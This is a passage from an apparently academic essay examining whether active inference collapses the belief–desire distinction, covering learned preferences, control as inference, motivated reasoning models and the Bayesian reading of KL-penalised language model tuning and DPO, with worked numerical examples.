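But if the preference distribution C is a belief about what agents of a certain kind observe, evidence about that kind should change what the agent pursues. An agent that learns that almost every agent of its kind has lived in a blue world must now favour blue. People don't seem to work like this. A woman who learns that most people in history were poor doesn't come to prefer poverty, even if she had expected otherwise. A defender could exclude such evidence and count only what is typical of healthy or flourishing agents, but would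 then have to define flourishing without relying on what the agents want.

The textbook passage suggests a different answer because it concerns the agent's preference for a course of action. An active-inference agent assigns a probability to each plan, and this probability is a forecast of what the agent will do. The thirsty agent that gave fetching water a probability of 0.85 fetches it 85% of the time. Merging belief and desire is most plausible here, because someone who has decided to fetch water normally expects to fetch it, and the decision makes that expectation true.

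But the agent gets this forecast of its own behaviour by comparing the likely results of each plan with C. If C changes, the forecast changes too, even though the agent has learned nothing about where the water is. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston say that the agent has an implicit belief that it will realise its preferences, which presupposes that it has preferences. So the probabilities of plans look more like intentions than desires. Junker and colleagues consider identifying intentions with selected plans and note that intentions would then be products of beliefs and desires, which some philosophers of action accept and others reject.

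### One kind of state, or all of agency

Junker and colleagues conclude that active inference can't be both parsimonious and universal. The version with optimistic priors has only one kind of state, but it can't explain everything about motivation and action. Adding preferences lets the theory explain more, but it also introduces states that work like desires, which reinforcement learning and Bayesian decision theory already have.

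The second option better describes a dieter who turns down a cake she knows she would enjoy. If the theory has only predictions, she has to keep predicting that she won't eat the cake. With separate preferences, she can recognise that the cake would satisfy her liking for rich food and still choose a plan that fits her diet, because that plan has higher precision.

Their other example is a donkey standing between two equally attractive bales of hay. If the predictions of going left and going right are equally precise, they argue, nothing in a theory that has only predictions can break the tie. They reject the reply that random noise would tip the balance, saying that the options would then no longer be equal. This objection is weaker, because noise could determine which way the donkey goes without making either bale seem better to it. A standard active-inference agent also picks at random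 between plans with equal scores.

A defender might object to having to choose between belief and desire. The theory can represent everything the agent needs as probabilities, and choose plans with one formula, while admitting that some of the probabilities act as goals. This simplifies the notation and method, which is useful to anyone building such an agent, but the claim that people have no desires would require all the probabilities to play the same role. Junker and colleagues add that separating C from the forecasts does little good if both are learned by the same rule from the same evidence, because they would then converge.

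### The desert landscape

Friston's deeper reason for rejecting the distinction between belief and desire comes from the free energy principle. Anything that persists has to stay within its characteristic range of states. A fish that regularly left the water, for example, would soon die. On this view, once we have described the states that fish occupy and how they return to them, we add nothing by saying that fish value water. Goals, rewards and drives are then no longer separate parts of the mind. Junker and colleagues trace the name "desert landscape" for this view to Andy Clark, who resisted it, and say that Friston has at least sometimes endorsed it. Yon and colleagues quote Friston as saying that the landscape becomes "progressively deserted" as the theory absorbs one construct after another, and asking whether to celebrate or resist this.

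The view has attractions that the Humean theory lacks. Humeans usually take an agent's basic desires as given, while Friston's approach might explain why different creatures pursue different things. It can also guide experiments where nobody knows what a system would find rewarding. Friston and colleagues discuss one such experiment, in which a network of living neurons in a dish reportedly learned to play the video game *Pong*. The principle implied that the cells would avoid unpredictability, so the experimenters delivered unpredictable noise to them whenever they missed the ball, and the cells came to hit it more often.

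This is a good reason to take the approach seriously, but it doesn't remove desire from the explanation. Friston and colleagues themselves describe surprise as what such a network "finds aversive", and an aversion to unpredictability is still an aversion, even if it is a very general one. They deny that reinforcement learning could explain the behaviour, but a critic could treat the noise as a punishment and say that the principle had correctly predicted what would punish the cells.

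Whether the principle eliminates desires depends on which of two readings distinguished by Junker and colleagues one adopts. On the first, organisms survive because a mechanism inside them minimises free energy. This would rule out desires only if no such mechanism could contain them. The agent that prefers red seems to be a counterexample, at least if scoring plans by expected free energy counts as minimising free energy. Junker and colleagues also point out that models using expected free energy don't have to assume the principle.

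On the other reading, the principle is only a redescription. Every system that maintains itself behaves as if it minimised free energy, but the processes responsible may be quite different in a rock, a drop of oil and a person, and the person's could include desires. This reading also makes it harder to argue that desires are really beliefs. A description that fits a rock doesn't commit us to either, so if it shows that people have no real desires, it gives no better reason to think that they have real beliefs.

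In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston explains that his phrase "as if" means a mathematical equivalence that allows several interpretations. The equivalence can be exact. An astronomer can describe the moon's motion exactly by treating it as a sphere with a position and a velocity, whereas someone who wants to land there has to know about its craters. Similarly, he argues, inference can be an exact description of the activity of large groups of neurons at a suitable scale.

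His essay is about models and doesn't discuss desire, but a Humean can use the comparison. The moon has craters even though an exact description of its orbit leaves them out. Likewise, an exact description of the brain as an inference process could leave out a distinction that matters for explaining why someone reached for a glass. To find out whether the brain has separate states for what is likely and what is worth pursuing, researchers have to look at how it works, including cases where people seem to expect one outcome but pursue another.

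### Addiction and compulsion

Yon and colleagues offer two such cases. People with drug addictions can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it, and studies indicate that separate mechanisms underlie "liking" and "wanting". People with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things they believe have no effect. Yon and colleagues argue that these experiences are hard to explain without distinguishing belief-like from desire-like mechanisms.

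People with addictions can keep taking a drug after they stop expecting it to be pleasant, which counts against a theory that treats expecting pleasure from a drug and being motivated to take it as the same state. But this evidence doesn't show that the motivation is something other than a prediction. Yon and colleagues themselves describe liking as an expectation about how pleasant the drug will be, and wanting as an expectation about one's own future actions. An active-inference model could represent these separately, as a forecast of pleasure and a high probability for the plan of taking the drug. The model would then need to explain why the plan is so probable when little pleasure is forecast.

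Obsessive-compulsive disorder is hard to explain on either view. In an active-inference model, C doesn't favor an action that the agent believes is useless, because the action doesn't change which observations the agent expects. The usual Humean explanation also requires the agent to believe that the action will serve some end. If a man checks a lock for the tenth time while believing that checking achieves nothing, a desire for a locked door doesn't explain why he does it. The Humean can say that he wants to check for its own sake, or that he wants relief from anxiety and believes that checking will bring it. A defender of active inference can similarly add relief to the preferred observations.

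The clinical cases are therefore evidence for at least two states that can vary separately. They favour models with a separate C over models with a single optimistic prior, but do not show whether both states have the mathematical form of predictions. Yon and colleagues recognised that newer models might restore the distinction between belief and desire by separating predictions about the world from predictions about the agent's own possible actions. In 2020 they wrote that no theorist had yet taken this step and that they would welcome it.

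### Why a preference moves anyone

Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, respond to the worry that the theory has no mathematical term for desire. According to Junker and colleagues, they argue that some terms in expected free energy play the same role as desires in everyday psychology and have the same world-to-mind direction of fit, so an organism that conforms to the free energy principle can still have desires. Junker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion but focus more on scientific theories of action, and on how an agent acquires its preferences, than on everyday psychology.

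This makes the mathematical and psychological vocabularies compatible, since the same term can be called a "belief" in the equations and a desire in the description of the person. It does not yet explain why a preference leads to action.

*Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, by Julian Kiverstein, Mark Miller and Erik Rietveld (2024), makes this point with an example from Smith and colleagues. One agent strongly desires ice cream, another weakly desires it, and a third doesn't desire it at all. As Kiverstein and colleagues read Smith and colleagues, the first agent has the largest discrepancy between its present situation and the future it prefers, which explains why it seeks ice cream so urgently. Kiverstein and colleagues ask why an agent couldn't register a large discrepancy and be unmoved by it. They think this account leaves out the fact that eating ice cream matters to the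 agent.

The agent in the blue world gives another reason to doubt that the size of the discrepancy motivates action. Suppose it opens the last door and finds more blue. Every plan now scores 2.22, so the agent has no reason to choose one over another, even though the discrepancy is as large as it has ever been. The agent acts on differences between its plans' scores, so a small discrepancy that it can reduce will motivate it more than a larger one that it can't.

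Kiverstein and colleagues explain mattering in terms of affect, which they define as a lack of indifference to one's own existence. They take the idea of "first priors" from Micah Allen and Manos Tsakiris, who use it for expectations about bodily conditions that an organism must maintain, such as a core temperature between about 36.5 and 37.5°C. Because this temperature is normally stable, the brain can predict it very reliably, so any deviation produces a highly precise prediction error that takes priority over other matters. The person feels the deviation as bad, and this feeling prepares the body to act.

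Many human motives don't serve the body in this way, and some people seek out danger for the thrill. Kiverstein and colleagues therefore extend first priors to the habits and skills that make up a person's way of life, such as a morning coffee, a trade or a second language. They argue that a person maintains an identity, of which survival is only one part. Affect also helps set precision from moment to moment. In a model they take from Casper Hesp and colleagues, an agent that reduces its errors better than expected gains confidence in its plans, which feels good. An agent that does worse than expected feels bad and falls back on its habits.

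This makes the theory's account of motivation more realistic, because a feeling that quickens the heart and tenses the muscles is connected to action in a way that a bare probability is not. But it does little to support merging belief with desire. If affect is only another prediction error, we still need to explain why the agent cares about it. If affect includes an evaluation of what is good or bad for the agent, the account explains motivation by adding something a Humean would count as part of desire. Extending first priors to habits also raises the problem of the nail-biter again, since his habit is well established but he would like to be rid of it.

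Kiverstein and colleagues would resist the choice between belief and desire for another reason. They don't think that a desire has to represent an outcome. When a stranger stands too close in a lift, the situation makes people uneasy and prompts them to move back, without their first picturing a better distance. On this view, desire is a general tendency to improve one's "grip" on a situation, as when someone finds the right distance from a painting or the right focus on a microscope. This description suits skilled and habitual action, but it fits a desire for something remote less well. A woman who hopes that a law will change in thirty years has no present situation to get a better grip on, and it is hard to say what she wants without mentioning the outcome.

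### Expecting to feel better

Krupnik uses affect to argue more directly that the dichotomy is unnecessary. He distinguishes motivation from desire. Bacteria move towards food automatically, and people carry out many habits without wanting anything in particular. Desire becomes useful only when an animal can put off acting. For example, a honeybee can watch another bee's dance to the end before flying off to find the food. While an animal waits, it can explore its options and register how it feels about them.

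The top level of his hierarchy is "raw desire", a conscious expectation of feeling better. Lower levels turn this into more specific goals and plans. He says his raw desire for a candy is "not about the candy" but about himself feeling better. Desire is therefore a kind of belief about the agent's own affect. This would explain why people with the same bodily needs and opportunities choose different things, since they have learned different ways to feel better.

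One of his arguments for this is that the brain has no direct access to the outside world, so it can desire only its own internal states. If that were valid, nobody could have a belief about candy either. The claim that people always ultimately want to feel better is also doubtful. Parents who buy life insurance want their children to be secure after they die, when they will feel nothing.

Krupnik also replies to Yon and colleagues about obsessive-compulsive disorder. He argues that when compulsive handwashing begins, the patient both predicts and desires clean hands. Washing briefly relieves the distress, which makes the plan to wash more precise and so more likely next time. Most people dislike dirty hands but don't wash them compulsively. Krupnik suggests that patients do because they can't put off washing long enough to consider not doing it. He cites evidence that patients tolerate distress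 poorly and that a brain network associated with thinking about oneself stays too active when they turn to an outside task. The standard treatment, in which patients practise not carrying out the compulsion, fits this account.

It plausibly explains how the disorder develops, and it supplies the relief that the Humean explanation also needed. But he adds that an established compulsion, which the patient now predicts with high precision, is hard to control "despite the person's conscious desire and effort". The patient expects to wash but desires not to, so the expectation and the desire are again different states.

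The same thing happens in Krupnik's example of a hungry person who finds the fridge empty and decides to wait for lunch. The hunger will get worse until then, so the person has to revise their expectation of feeling better. Krupnik describes them as "predicting/desiring" a temporary drop in how they feel, and compares this to tolerating distress. But someone who waits for lunch expects to feel hungrier without wanting to. They put up with it because they want something else more, such as saving a trip to the shop. An agent with a single state for both belief and desire would have to stop wanting to feel better to predict correctly that it will feel worse.

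Researchers could test some of his proposal's claims. If raw desire starts in the brain network he has in mind, activity there should come before a goal-directed desire and the accompanying dopamine release. He knows of no data on this but thinks an imaging study could provide them. He also knows of no explicit simulation of an active-inference agent that defers its actions in the way he describes.

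## How preferences are learned, and how they can distort beliefs

In the models so far, the designer sets the preference distribution, C, and nothing the agent observes changes it. An agent that has to learn its own preferences needs a rule for updating C. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) uses the same kind of rule that updates the agent's beliefs, which in effect counts what the agent observes. Here, merging belief and desire changes the agent's behaviour as well as how we describe it.

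### Learning to like holes

One reason to have agents learn their preferences is that reward functions are hard to write, and an agent with a badly written one can learn the wrong behaviour. Sajid and colleagues also think that reinforcement learning defines reward circularly, so that people go to the café because coffee is rewarding, and coffee is rewarding because people go to the café for it. Their agent needs no external reward because it comes to prefer the outcomes it finds it can reach.

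The agent starts with an equal count for every outcome and raises an outcome's count each time that outcome is observed. C gives each outcome a probability equal to its share of the total count. The counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a common tool for learning probabilities. Suppose the outcomes are a good, a bad and a neutral score, each with a starting count of one, and the agent observes the bad score five times. The counts are now 1, 6 and 1, so C gives the bad score 0.75 and the good score 0.125. If the agent can choose between a certain good score and a certain bad score, and γ = 1, it picks the bad score six times out of seven.

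Sajid and colleagues tried the rule on a 3 × 3 version of FrozenLake, a simple game in which the player tries to cross the ice to a Frisbee without falling into a hole. When they fixed C to favour the good score over the bad one by about 3,000 to one, the agent reached the Frisbee almost every time. When C was flat and the agent couldn't change it, the agent reached the Frisbee about half the time, because finding either the hole or the Frisbee revealed where the other was.

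Sajid and colleagues then let the agent learn its preferences, C, with no initial preference for any outcome. In some runs it came across the hole first. An agent in the hole stays there, so it repeatedly observed the bad score and came to prefer it. In other runs it kept ending up at the Frisbee and came to prefer that. When the agent had to learn about the lake as well as its preferences, it explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole. They describe it as concluding, "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes".

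They argue that the hole-seeking agent succeeds by the standards of active inference, because it learns a consistent way of behaving and persists over time. They accept that a designer who wants the game solved would not want such an agent, and can specify C instead.

The agent persists only because a fall does it no harm and the next episode starts afresh. An animal that fell through the ice might die before it could count a second fall. Sajid and colleagues could answer that natural selection removes animals that learn to like such things, but the survivors' dislike of falling would then be inherited rather than learned by counting.

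Learning C by counting also brings back the dark-room problem. With a fixed C, the person in the earlier example left no matter how long they had been inside. Suppose we instead treat the percentages in that C, 4 for darkness and 24 for each of the four street scenes, as counts, and add one for each further observation of darkness. After 92 of these observations, C gives darkness 50% and each street scene 12.5%, so staying and leaving both score 0.69. After one more, staying scores better, and each further hour in the room makes staying more attractive.

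### The spaghetti diner

Junker and colleagues object to the rule with the example of a diner in an Italian village with only one restaurant. He doesn't understand the menu, so he orders a different dish each night until he knows how everything tastes. Then he starts to learn what he prefers by ordering at random and keeping a tally of his choices. By chance he has spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, so he begins to favour it, which adds to its tally, and he ends up happily eating spaghetti for the rest of his life.

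When γ is high, even a small lead in the tally can make him choose one dish almost every time. Suppose the tally is six plates of spaghetti to four of lasagne, and he now chooses between the two. With γ = 1 he orders spaghetti 60% of the time, but with γ = 8 he orders it 96% of the time.

The tally doesn't record how the food tasted. As Junker and colleagues point out, people can often tell whether they like a dish after one bite, and they don't have to learn to dislike pain. The diner might also get tired of spaghetti, but under the counting rule every plate makes him like it more.

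Junker and colleagues think the example leaves active inference with a dilemma. If the same rule updates C and the agent's forecasts from the same evidence, the diner will both expect and like spaghetti every evening, and the theory can't explain how anyone comes to like one thing and expect another. If the same evidence changes C and the forecasts differently, the agent has a separate way of learning values, as the Humean would expect. Junker and colleagues recommend the second option. They would treat C as a placeholder for some non-Bayesian learning mechanism, which could come from reinforcement learning. They think nothing in the models rules this out, and that the only obstacle is the ambition to explain the whole mind with prior beliefs and Bayesian updating.

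The dilemma also affects the claim in *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on how to describe agency in AI systems, that active inference preserves the Humean distinction because preferences and beliefs have separate places in the model. The paper argues that unexpected behaviour must come from an agent's beliefs, preferences or modelling assumptions, since the way it decides is always the same. This works well when a designer has set C. But if the tables for beliefs and preferences record the same observations, keeping them separate doesn't guarantee that beliefs and preferences are separate states. Calling the hole-seeker's preference unusual also doesn't explain how the agent got it.

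People do come to like some things through exposure, such as coffee or a song that keeps playing on the radio, so counting may describe part of how tastes form. But people also tire of songs they have heard too often, and long exposure didn't make the nail-biter like his habit.

Another reply is that the agent should learn its preferences from its choices instead of from whatever happens to it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how a single probabilistic model can both find the best actions for given rewards and infer the rewards from observed behaviour. An agent that inferred its own rewards this way would learn nothing about its tastes from falling into a hole it didn't know was there. But this method can only find preferences that already guide the agent's choices. The diner ordered at random, so his early choices don't reflect a preference.

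A better reply still uses Bayesian updating, but to learn which dishes the diner is likely to enjoy, which is an ordinary belief. He observes how much he enjoys each meal, while C stays fixed and favours enjoyment. Suppose he has enjoyed spaghetti two times out of twenty, and enjoyed lasagne the one time he had it. If he starts with one imaginary good meal and one imaginary bad meal for each dish, he now expects to enjoy spaghetti 3 times in 22, or 14% of the time, and lasagne two times in three. He orders lasagne, even though he has eaten far more spaghetti. Planning from a fixed goal dealt with Klein's contaminated water in the same way.

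So Junker and colleagues go too far if they mean that all value learning needs a non-Bayesian rule. An agent can use ordinary Bayesian updating to learn what to pursue as a means to an end. But this requires a basic preference that the evidence doesn't change, so a Humean can accept every step. Such updating also doesn't explain how people come to care about something new for its own sake, as when a man takes up birdwatching to please a friend and carries on after the friend has moved away.

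### Treating success as observed

In these examples, the agent's experience shapes its preferences. Preferences can also distort an agent's beliefs, as they do in the simplest version of control as inference. That method gave a sensible answer in the drinking example, where the person took a sober evening as given.

The usual reference is Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018). *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) describes it as the clearest statement of the approach. Levine adds a variable to the agent's model that stands for success and is either true or false at each step. The probability that it is true after a given state and action is exp(reward). Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability, and subtracting the highest possible reward from all of them always ensures this. The agent then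 infers its actions as though it had observed success at every step.

This works well when the results of actions are certain. The probability of a sequence of actions is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the best sequence is also the most probable. Researchers can therefore use any technique for approximate inference to find good plans.

Chance causes a problem. Suppose an agent can choose between two actions, with equal prior odds. A has a reward of −2 for certain. B has a reward of 0 or −8 with equal chance, so its average is −4 and A is better on average. Conditioning on success gives:

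```
p(success | A) = exp(−2)                      ≈ 0.135
p(success | B) = 0.5 exp(0) + 0.5 exp(−8)     ≈ 0.500

p(B | success)              = 0.500 / (0.500 + 0.135)  ≈ 0.79
p(reward of 0 | B, success) = 0.5 / 0.50017            ≈ 0.9997
```

The agent picks B, the worse action, 79% of the time. It would still do so if B's loss were 1,000 instead of 8, because exp(−8) is already close to zero. The drinking example avoided this problem because it had only two outcomes, so the plan most likely to lead to the good one was also the best plan.

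The wishful thinking enters in the last line of the calculation. 99.97% is the correct answer to "if I chose B and it went well, which outcome did I probably get?", but it is badly wrong as a forecast of what B will lead to. An agent that relied on it as a forecast would pay almost nothing for insurance against the loss of 8, although the insurance would be worth 4 on average.

Levine explains the mistake as an assumption that the agent can shift the odds in its favour, with a penalty that depends on how far it moves them from the true odds. The penalty for turning an even chance into a near-certainty is ln 2, or 0.69, so this agent values B at about −0.69 instead of −4. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also treats the optimism as an artefact of exact inference in this model.

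The standard repair is to hold the model of the world fixed and infer only the actions. The chance of a loss after B stays at 50%, and the agent scores each action by its average reward, plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. It now picks A with probability exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−4)), which is 0.88. The repaired and unrepaired agents differ more when the rewards are scaled up. If all the rewards double, the repaired agent picks A 98% of the time, while the unrepaired one picks B 96% of the time.

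Levine shows that the repair is still a kind of inference. The agent looks for the distribution closest to the one conditioned on success, but only among those that don't change how likely each outcome is given its actions. Someone has to impose this restriction, because Bayes' rule treats a good choice and a lucky outcome alike when both make success more probable. Under the restriction, the agent may change its actions to fit the goal but must base its beliefs about the world on evidence. This is close to the contrast between the two directions of fit.

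The probability of success isn't an ordinary belief either, because it is defined from the reward, and nothing the agent observes could show that 0.135 is the wrong figure for A. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) makes the related criticism that the exp(reward) approach doesn't perform valid inference about which actions are optimal, and that the resulting agents can do poorly even in simple tasks if these need deep exploration. The repaired agent illustrates the first point, since it knows the odds and can be certain that A is better on average, yet gives B a probability of 12%. That number reflects how strongly the agent favours A over B, not doubt about which is better.

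### Where each framework puts the goal

Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, put the two frameworks into the same notation and conclude that they differ mainly in where they encode value. Control as inference adds the success variable to a model that otherwise describes the world as it is, while active inference biases the model's prior over observations towards the ones the agent favours, without adding a variable. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) likewise says that active inference encodes goals through priors and control as inference through conditioning.

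The choice affects how the agents explore. Information gain leads an active-inference agent to look at whatever it is unsure about. Control as inference has only the bonus for varied choices, so its agent explores at random, though it favours states that produce predictable observations. Millidge and colleagues think this preference helps the agent stay where it can tell what is happening.

Millidge and colleagues also built a variant of active inference that puts the bias in the likelihood, p(o|s), instead of the prior. When the agent can observe the state directly, this variant has the same objective as control as inference. But unlike control as inference, which has a separate variable for value, the variant uses the observations to represent it, so the agent can no longer use them to learn, without bias, how states produce what it sees.

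They conclude from this that control as inference fits the philosophical view that perception should represent the world accurately and that planning comes afterwards. In active inference, they argue, biased perception is crucial to acting well, and the model "preferentially predicts our preferences being fulfilled". That sounds like wishful thinking, so one might expect an active-inference agent to choose B as well.

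With a separate C, it usually doesn't. Let C be proportional to exp(reward), so that it gives 0.88 to a reward of 0, 0.12 to −2 and 0.0003 to −8. The agent observes its reward directly, so there is no ambiguity. The expected free energies are 2.13 for A and 3.43 for B, and with γ = 1 the agent chooses A 79% of the time:

| Method | Chance of choosing A | Chance of a loss of 8 if it chooses B, by its own forecast |
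|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on success | 21% | 0.03% |
| Control as inference with a fixed model of the world | 88% | 50% |
| Expected free energy with a separate C | 79% | 50% |

The active-inference agent values B a little more than the repaired agent does because, as with the gamble on water, it gets credit for finding out which reward it received. But its estimate of the odds isn't distorted. Even in Millidge and colleagues' formula for expected free energy, the agent averages over the observations it predicts and uses the biased distribution only to score them. Their description of a biased model of the world fits optimistic priors much better, since there a single distribution has to both predict observations and score them.

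The frameworks may not differ fundamentally. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) starts from a version of optimal control in which the agent can't fully observe the state, and derives a formulation equivalent to active inference. If so, a modeller can build similar agents with either framework, and whether those agents think wishfully depends on whether their preferences can alter their forecasts.

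### Preferring to believe

For an engineer, a preference that alters a forecast is a fault to remove, but people do seem to believe some things because they would like them to be true. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, propose a model of how this happens. They extend C so that an agent can have preferences about its own beliefs as well as about what it observes. The agent then adopts the belief, q(s), with the highest value of

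```
U(q, o) − λ KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)]
```

U is how useful or pleasant the belief is to hold, given the observation o, and p(s) is what the agent believed before. The second term penalizes the agent for changing its mind. If λ is close to zero, the agent can believe whatever it likes, and if λ is very large, nothing will change its mind.

This is closely related to the fault in control as inference. For action B, if U is the average reward that the agent expects and λ is 1, the belief with the highest value gives the lucky outcome a probability of 99.97%, the same as conditioning on success did.

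People can't usually ignore evidence completely, so Hyland and Albarracin include in U a term, weighted by α, for how well the belief explains what the agent has observed. If all beliefs are equally pleasant and both weights are 1, the agent minimises ordinary variational free energy and updates by Bayes' rule.

Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.3 to a claim they would like to be true, and values full belief in it one unit more than full disbelief. They then see evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is false. Bayes' rule would lower their probability to 0.10. With both weights at 1, it falls only to 0.23. With λ at 10, it falls only to 0.29, but mostly because a high λ penalizes any change in belief.

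Hyland and Albarracin's simulations produce patterns that resemble familiar human biases. Two agents with the same starting belief and the same evidence, but opposite wishes, come to disagree. For example, if both start at 0.5 and the evidence is uninformative, their beliefs move to 0.73 and 0.27 when λ is 1. Higher values of λ and α bring their beliefs closer together, though not necessarily to the belief that Bayes' rule gives.

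Another simulation lets an agent choose between two pieces of evidence. When the welcome piece would change the agent's mind more than the unwelcome one, the agent picks the welcome piece if λ is low and the unwelcome one if λ is high. When the welcome piece would change its mind less, the agent always picks it. This is a simplified form of confirmation bias, because the agent can compare the beliefs each piece would leave it with, while someone choosing a newspaper has only a rough idea of what it will say.

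Hyland and Albarracin haven't tested the model on people, and say it needs testing. They cite evidence that changing one's mind can seem socially risky. In one set of studies, American partisans expected much more backlash from their own side for voicing dissent than they got. But fear of a backlash might only stop people from saying what they think. To show that it changes what they believe, researchers would need to measure their private beliefs, perhaps with bets that pay out for accuracy.

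In this model, motivated reasoning requires both a belief and a desire. The agent has a prior probability for the claim and a utility for believing it, and the utility distorts the belief by pulling it away from where the evidence would have put it. This influence of desire on belief does not show that the two are a single state. A Humean can accept it, since two separate states can still affect each other.

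The model also separates wanting something to be true from wanting to believe it. A man who badly wants to be healthy may still be quick to believe that he is ill, perhaps because false reassurance seems more dangerous to him than a needless visit to the doctor. Hyland and Albarracin's agent could likewise want to be healthy and prefer to believe that it is ill. An agent with only an optimistic prior about its health would expect to be well, and its desire for health could only strengthen that expectation.

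## Tuned language model probabilities as predictions and as preferences

In Hyland and Albarracin's model, a preference distorts a belief, but the modeller specifies the two separately and can tell how much each contributes. A language model tuned on human preferences has only one set of output probabilities, shaped by both the text it learned to predict and the answers people preferred.

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The system draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. A base model learns these probabilities only from existing text. If writers answer a certain question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, a good base model gives those answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Kenny compares this kind of prediction to how an organism has to predict its future sensations.

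A base model also reproduces people's mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A good model should be able to identify it but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Developers therefore tune the model, usually by having human raters compare pairs of answers and training a separate reward model to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its answers earn more reward.

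### The optimum of tuning

The standard objective rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving away from the base model:

```
maximise  E_tuned[r(y)] − β KL[tuned ‖ base]
```

Here y is an answer, r(y) is its reward, and β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the optimal model would give all its probability to the answer with the highest reward. They would want to avoid this "distribution collapse" even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because a language model should be able to produce varied text.

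To find the optimum, take −β out of the whole expression:

```
E_tuned[r(y)] − β KL[tuned ‖ base]
  = −β E_tuned[ln tuned(y) − ln base(y) − r(y)/β]
  = −β KL[tuned ‖ target] + β ln Z

where target(y) = base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z
```

Z is the number that makes the target's probabilities sum to one, and it doesn't depend on the tuned model. The objective is therefore highest when the remaining divergence is zero, which happens when the tuned model equals the target.

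Suppose raters like the answer "no", so that "no" earns a reward of 1 and "yes" earns 0, and let β be 0.5. Then exp(r/β) is 7.39 for "no" and 1 for "yes":

```
"no":   0.3 × 7.39 = 2.22
"yes":  0.7 × 1    = 0.70
Z = 2.22 + 0.70    = 2.92

tuned("no")  = 2.22 / 2.92 ≈ 0.76
tuned("yes") = 0.70 / 2.92 ≈ 0.24
```

The objective is then worth 0.54, compared with 0.30 if the model doesn't change and 0.40 if it always says "no".

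The formula is older than its use with language models. Korbak and colleagues interpreted it with the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the tuned model as the posterior. Subtracting 1 from both rewards, as in control as inference, makes exp(r/β) a probability. An answer of "no" then counts as a success with probability 1, and an answer of "yes" with probability exp(−2), or 0.135. Of 1,000 answers from the base model, about 300 are "no" and 700 are "yes". A filter that keeps every "no" and 13.5% of the "yes" answers leaves about 300 and 95, so 76% of the remaining answers are "no". Filtering the base model's answers this way gives the same distribution as tuning the model.

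Apart from its sign and scale, the tuning objective is a variational free energy, with the tuned model as the approximate posterior, q, and success as the observation. With the shifted rewards, tuning lowers the free energy from 1.40 to a minimum of 0.93, which is the surprise of success under the base model. The thirsty agent lowered its free energy in the same way when it revised its guess about its body. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence for an agent's whole sequence of states and notes that the proof is mathematically the same as the one that justifies variational inference.

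### Reading rewards from log-ratios

Taking logarithms of the optimum gives the reward in terms of the two models:

```
β ln( tuned(y) / base(y) ) = r(y) − β ln Z

"no":   0.5 × ln(0.76/0.3) ≈  0.46
"yes":  0.5 × ln(0.24/0.7) ≈ −0.54
```

The two values differ by 1, the difference in reward. The other term, β ln Z, is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Rafailov and colleagues' 2023 method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), relies on this. In the usual model of human comparisons, a rater's choice depends only on the difference between two rewards, so β ln Z cancels. Developers can then train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and treat the scaled log-ratio as an "implicit reward".

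Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, extended the result from whole answers to single tokens. In their version, the constant is the value of the current position, meaning the expected reward, minus the penalty, if an optimal model continues from there. The log-ratio measures how much better or worse a token is than that expectation. In the example, the prompt has a value of 0.54, so saying "no" is 0.46 better than expected and saying "yes" is 0.54 worse. They also took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250k and the job to a management position. The tuned model's log-ratios changed mainly at the wrong words, although its training had compared only whole summaries. This is one example, and they call for larger studies.

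Later work treats the formula as standard. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that DPO learns a reward model at its core, and *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) starts from the same log-ratio and per-prompt constant. But the reward calculated from a real model may not be the one that raters had in mind.

One reason is that training may not reach the optimum. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), DPO recovers the optimal model if the network being trained can represent it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that the Bayesian interpretation holds as training converges, and that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early. The log-ratio of a model whose training stopped early still corresponds to some reward, but not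 necessarily to the one used in training.

The "base" in the formula is usually a model that has already been fine-tuned on examples of good answers. Rafailov and colleagues explain that developers normally use this model as the reference for the penalty. The log-ratio therefore shows only what the last stage of training added, and leaves out any preferences the reference model had already learned from the examples.

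Even at the optimum, tuning can lower the probability of an answer that raters preferred. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) show that the log-ratio, averaged over the reference model's own answers, must be negative whenever tuning has changed the model. In the example, the average is 0.3 × 0.46 − 0.7 × 0.54, or about −0.24. Developers often train the reference model on the answers that raters chose, and the average is then over those chosen answers. Only a comparison between two answers to the same prompt gives evidence of which one the raters preferred.

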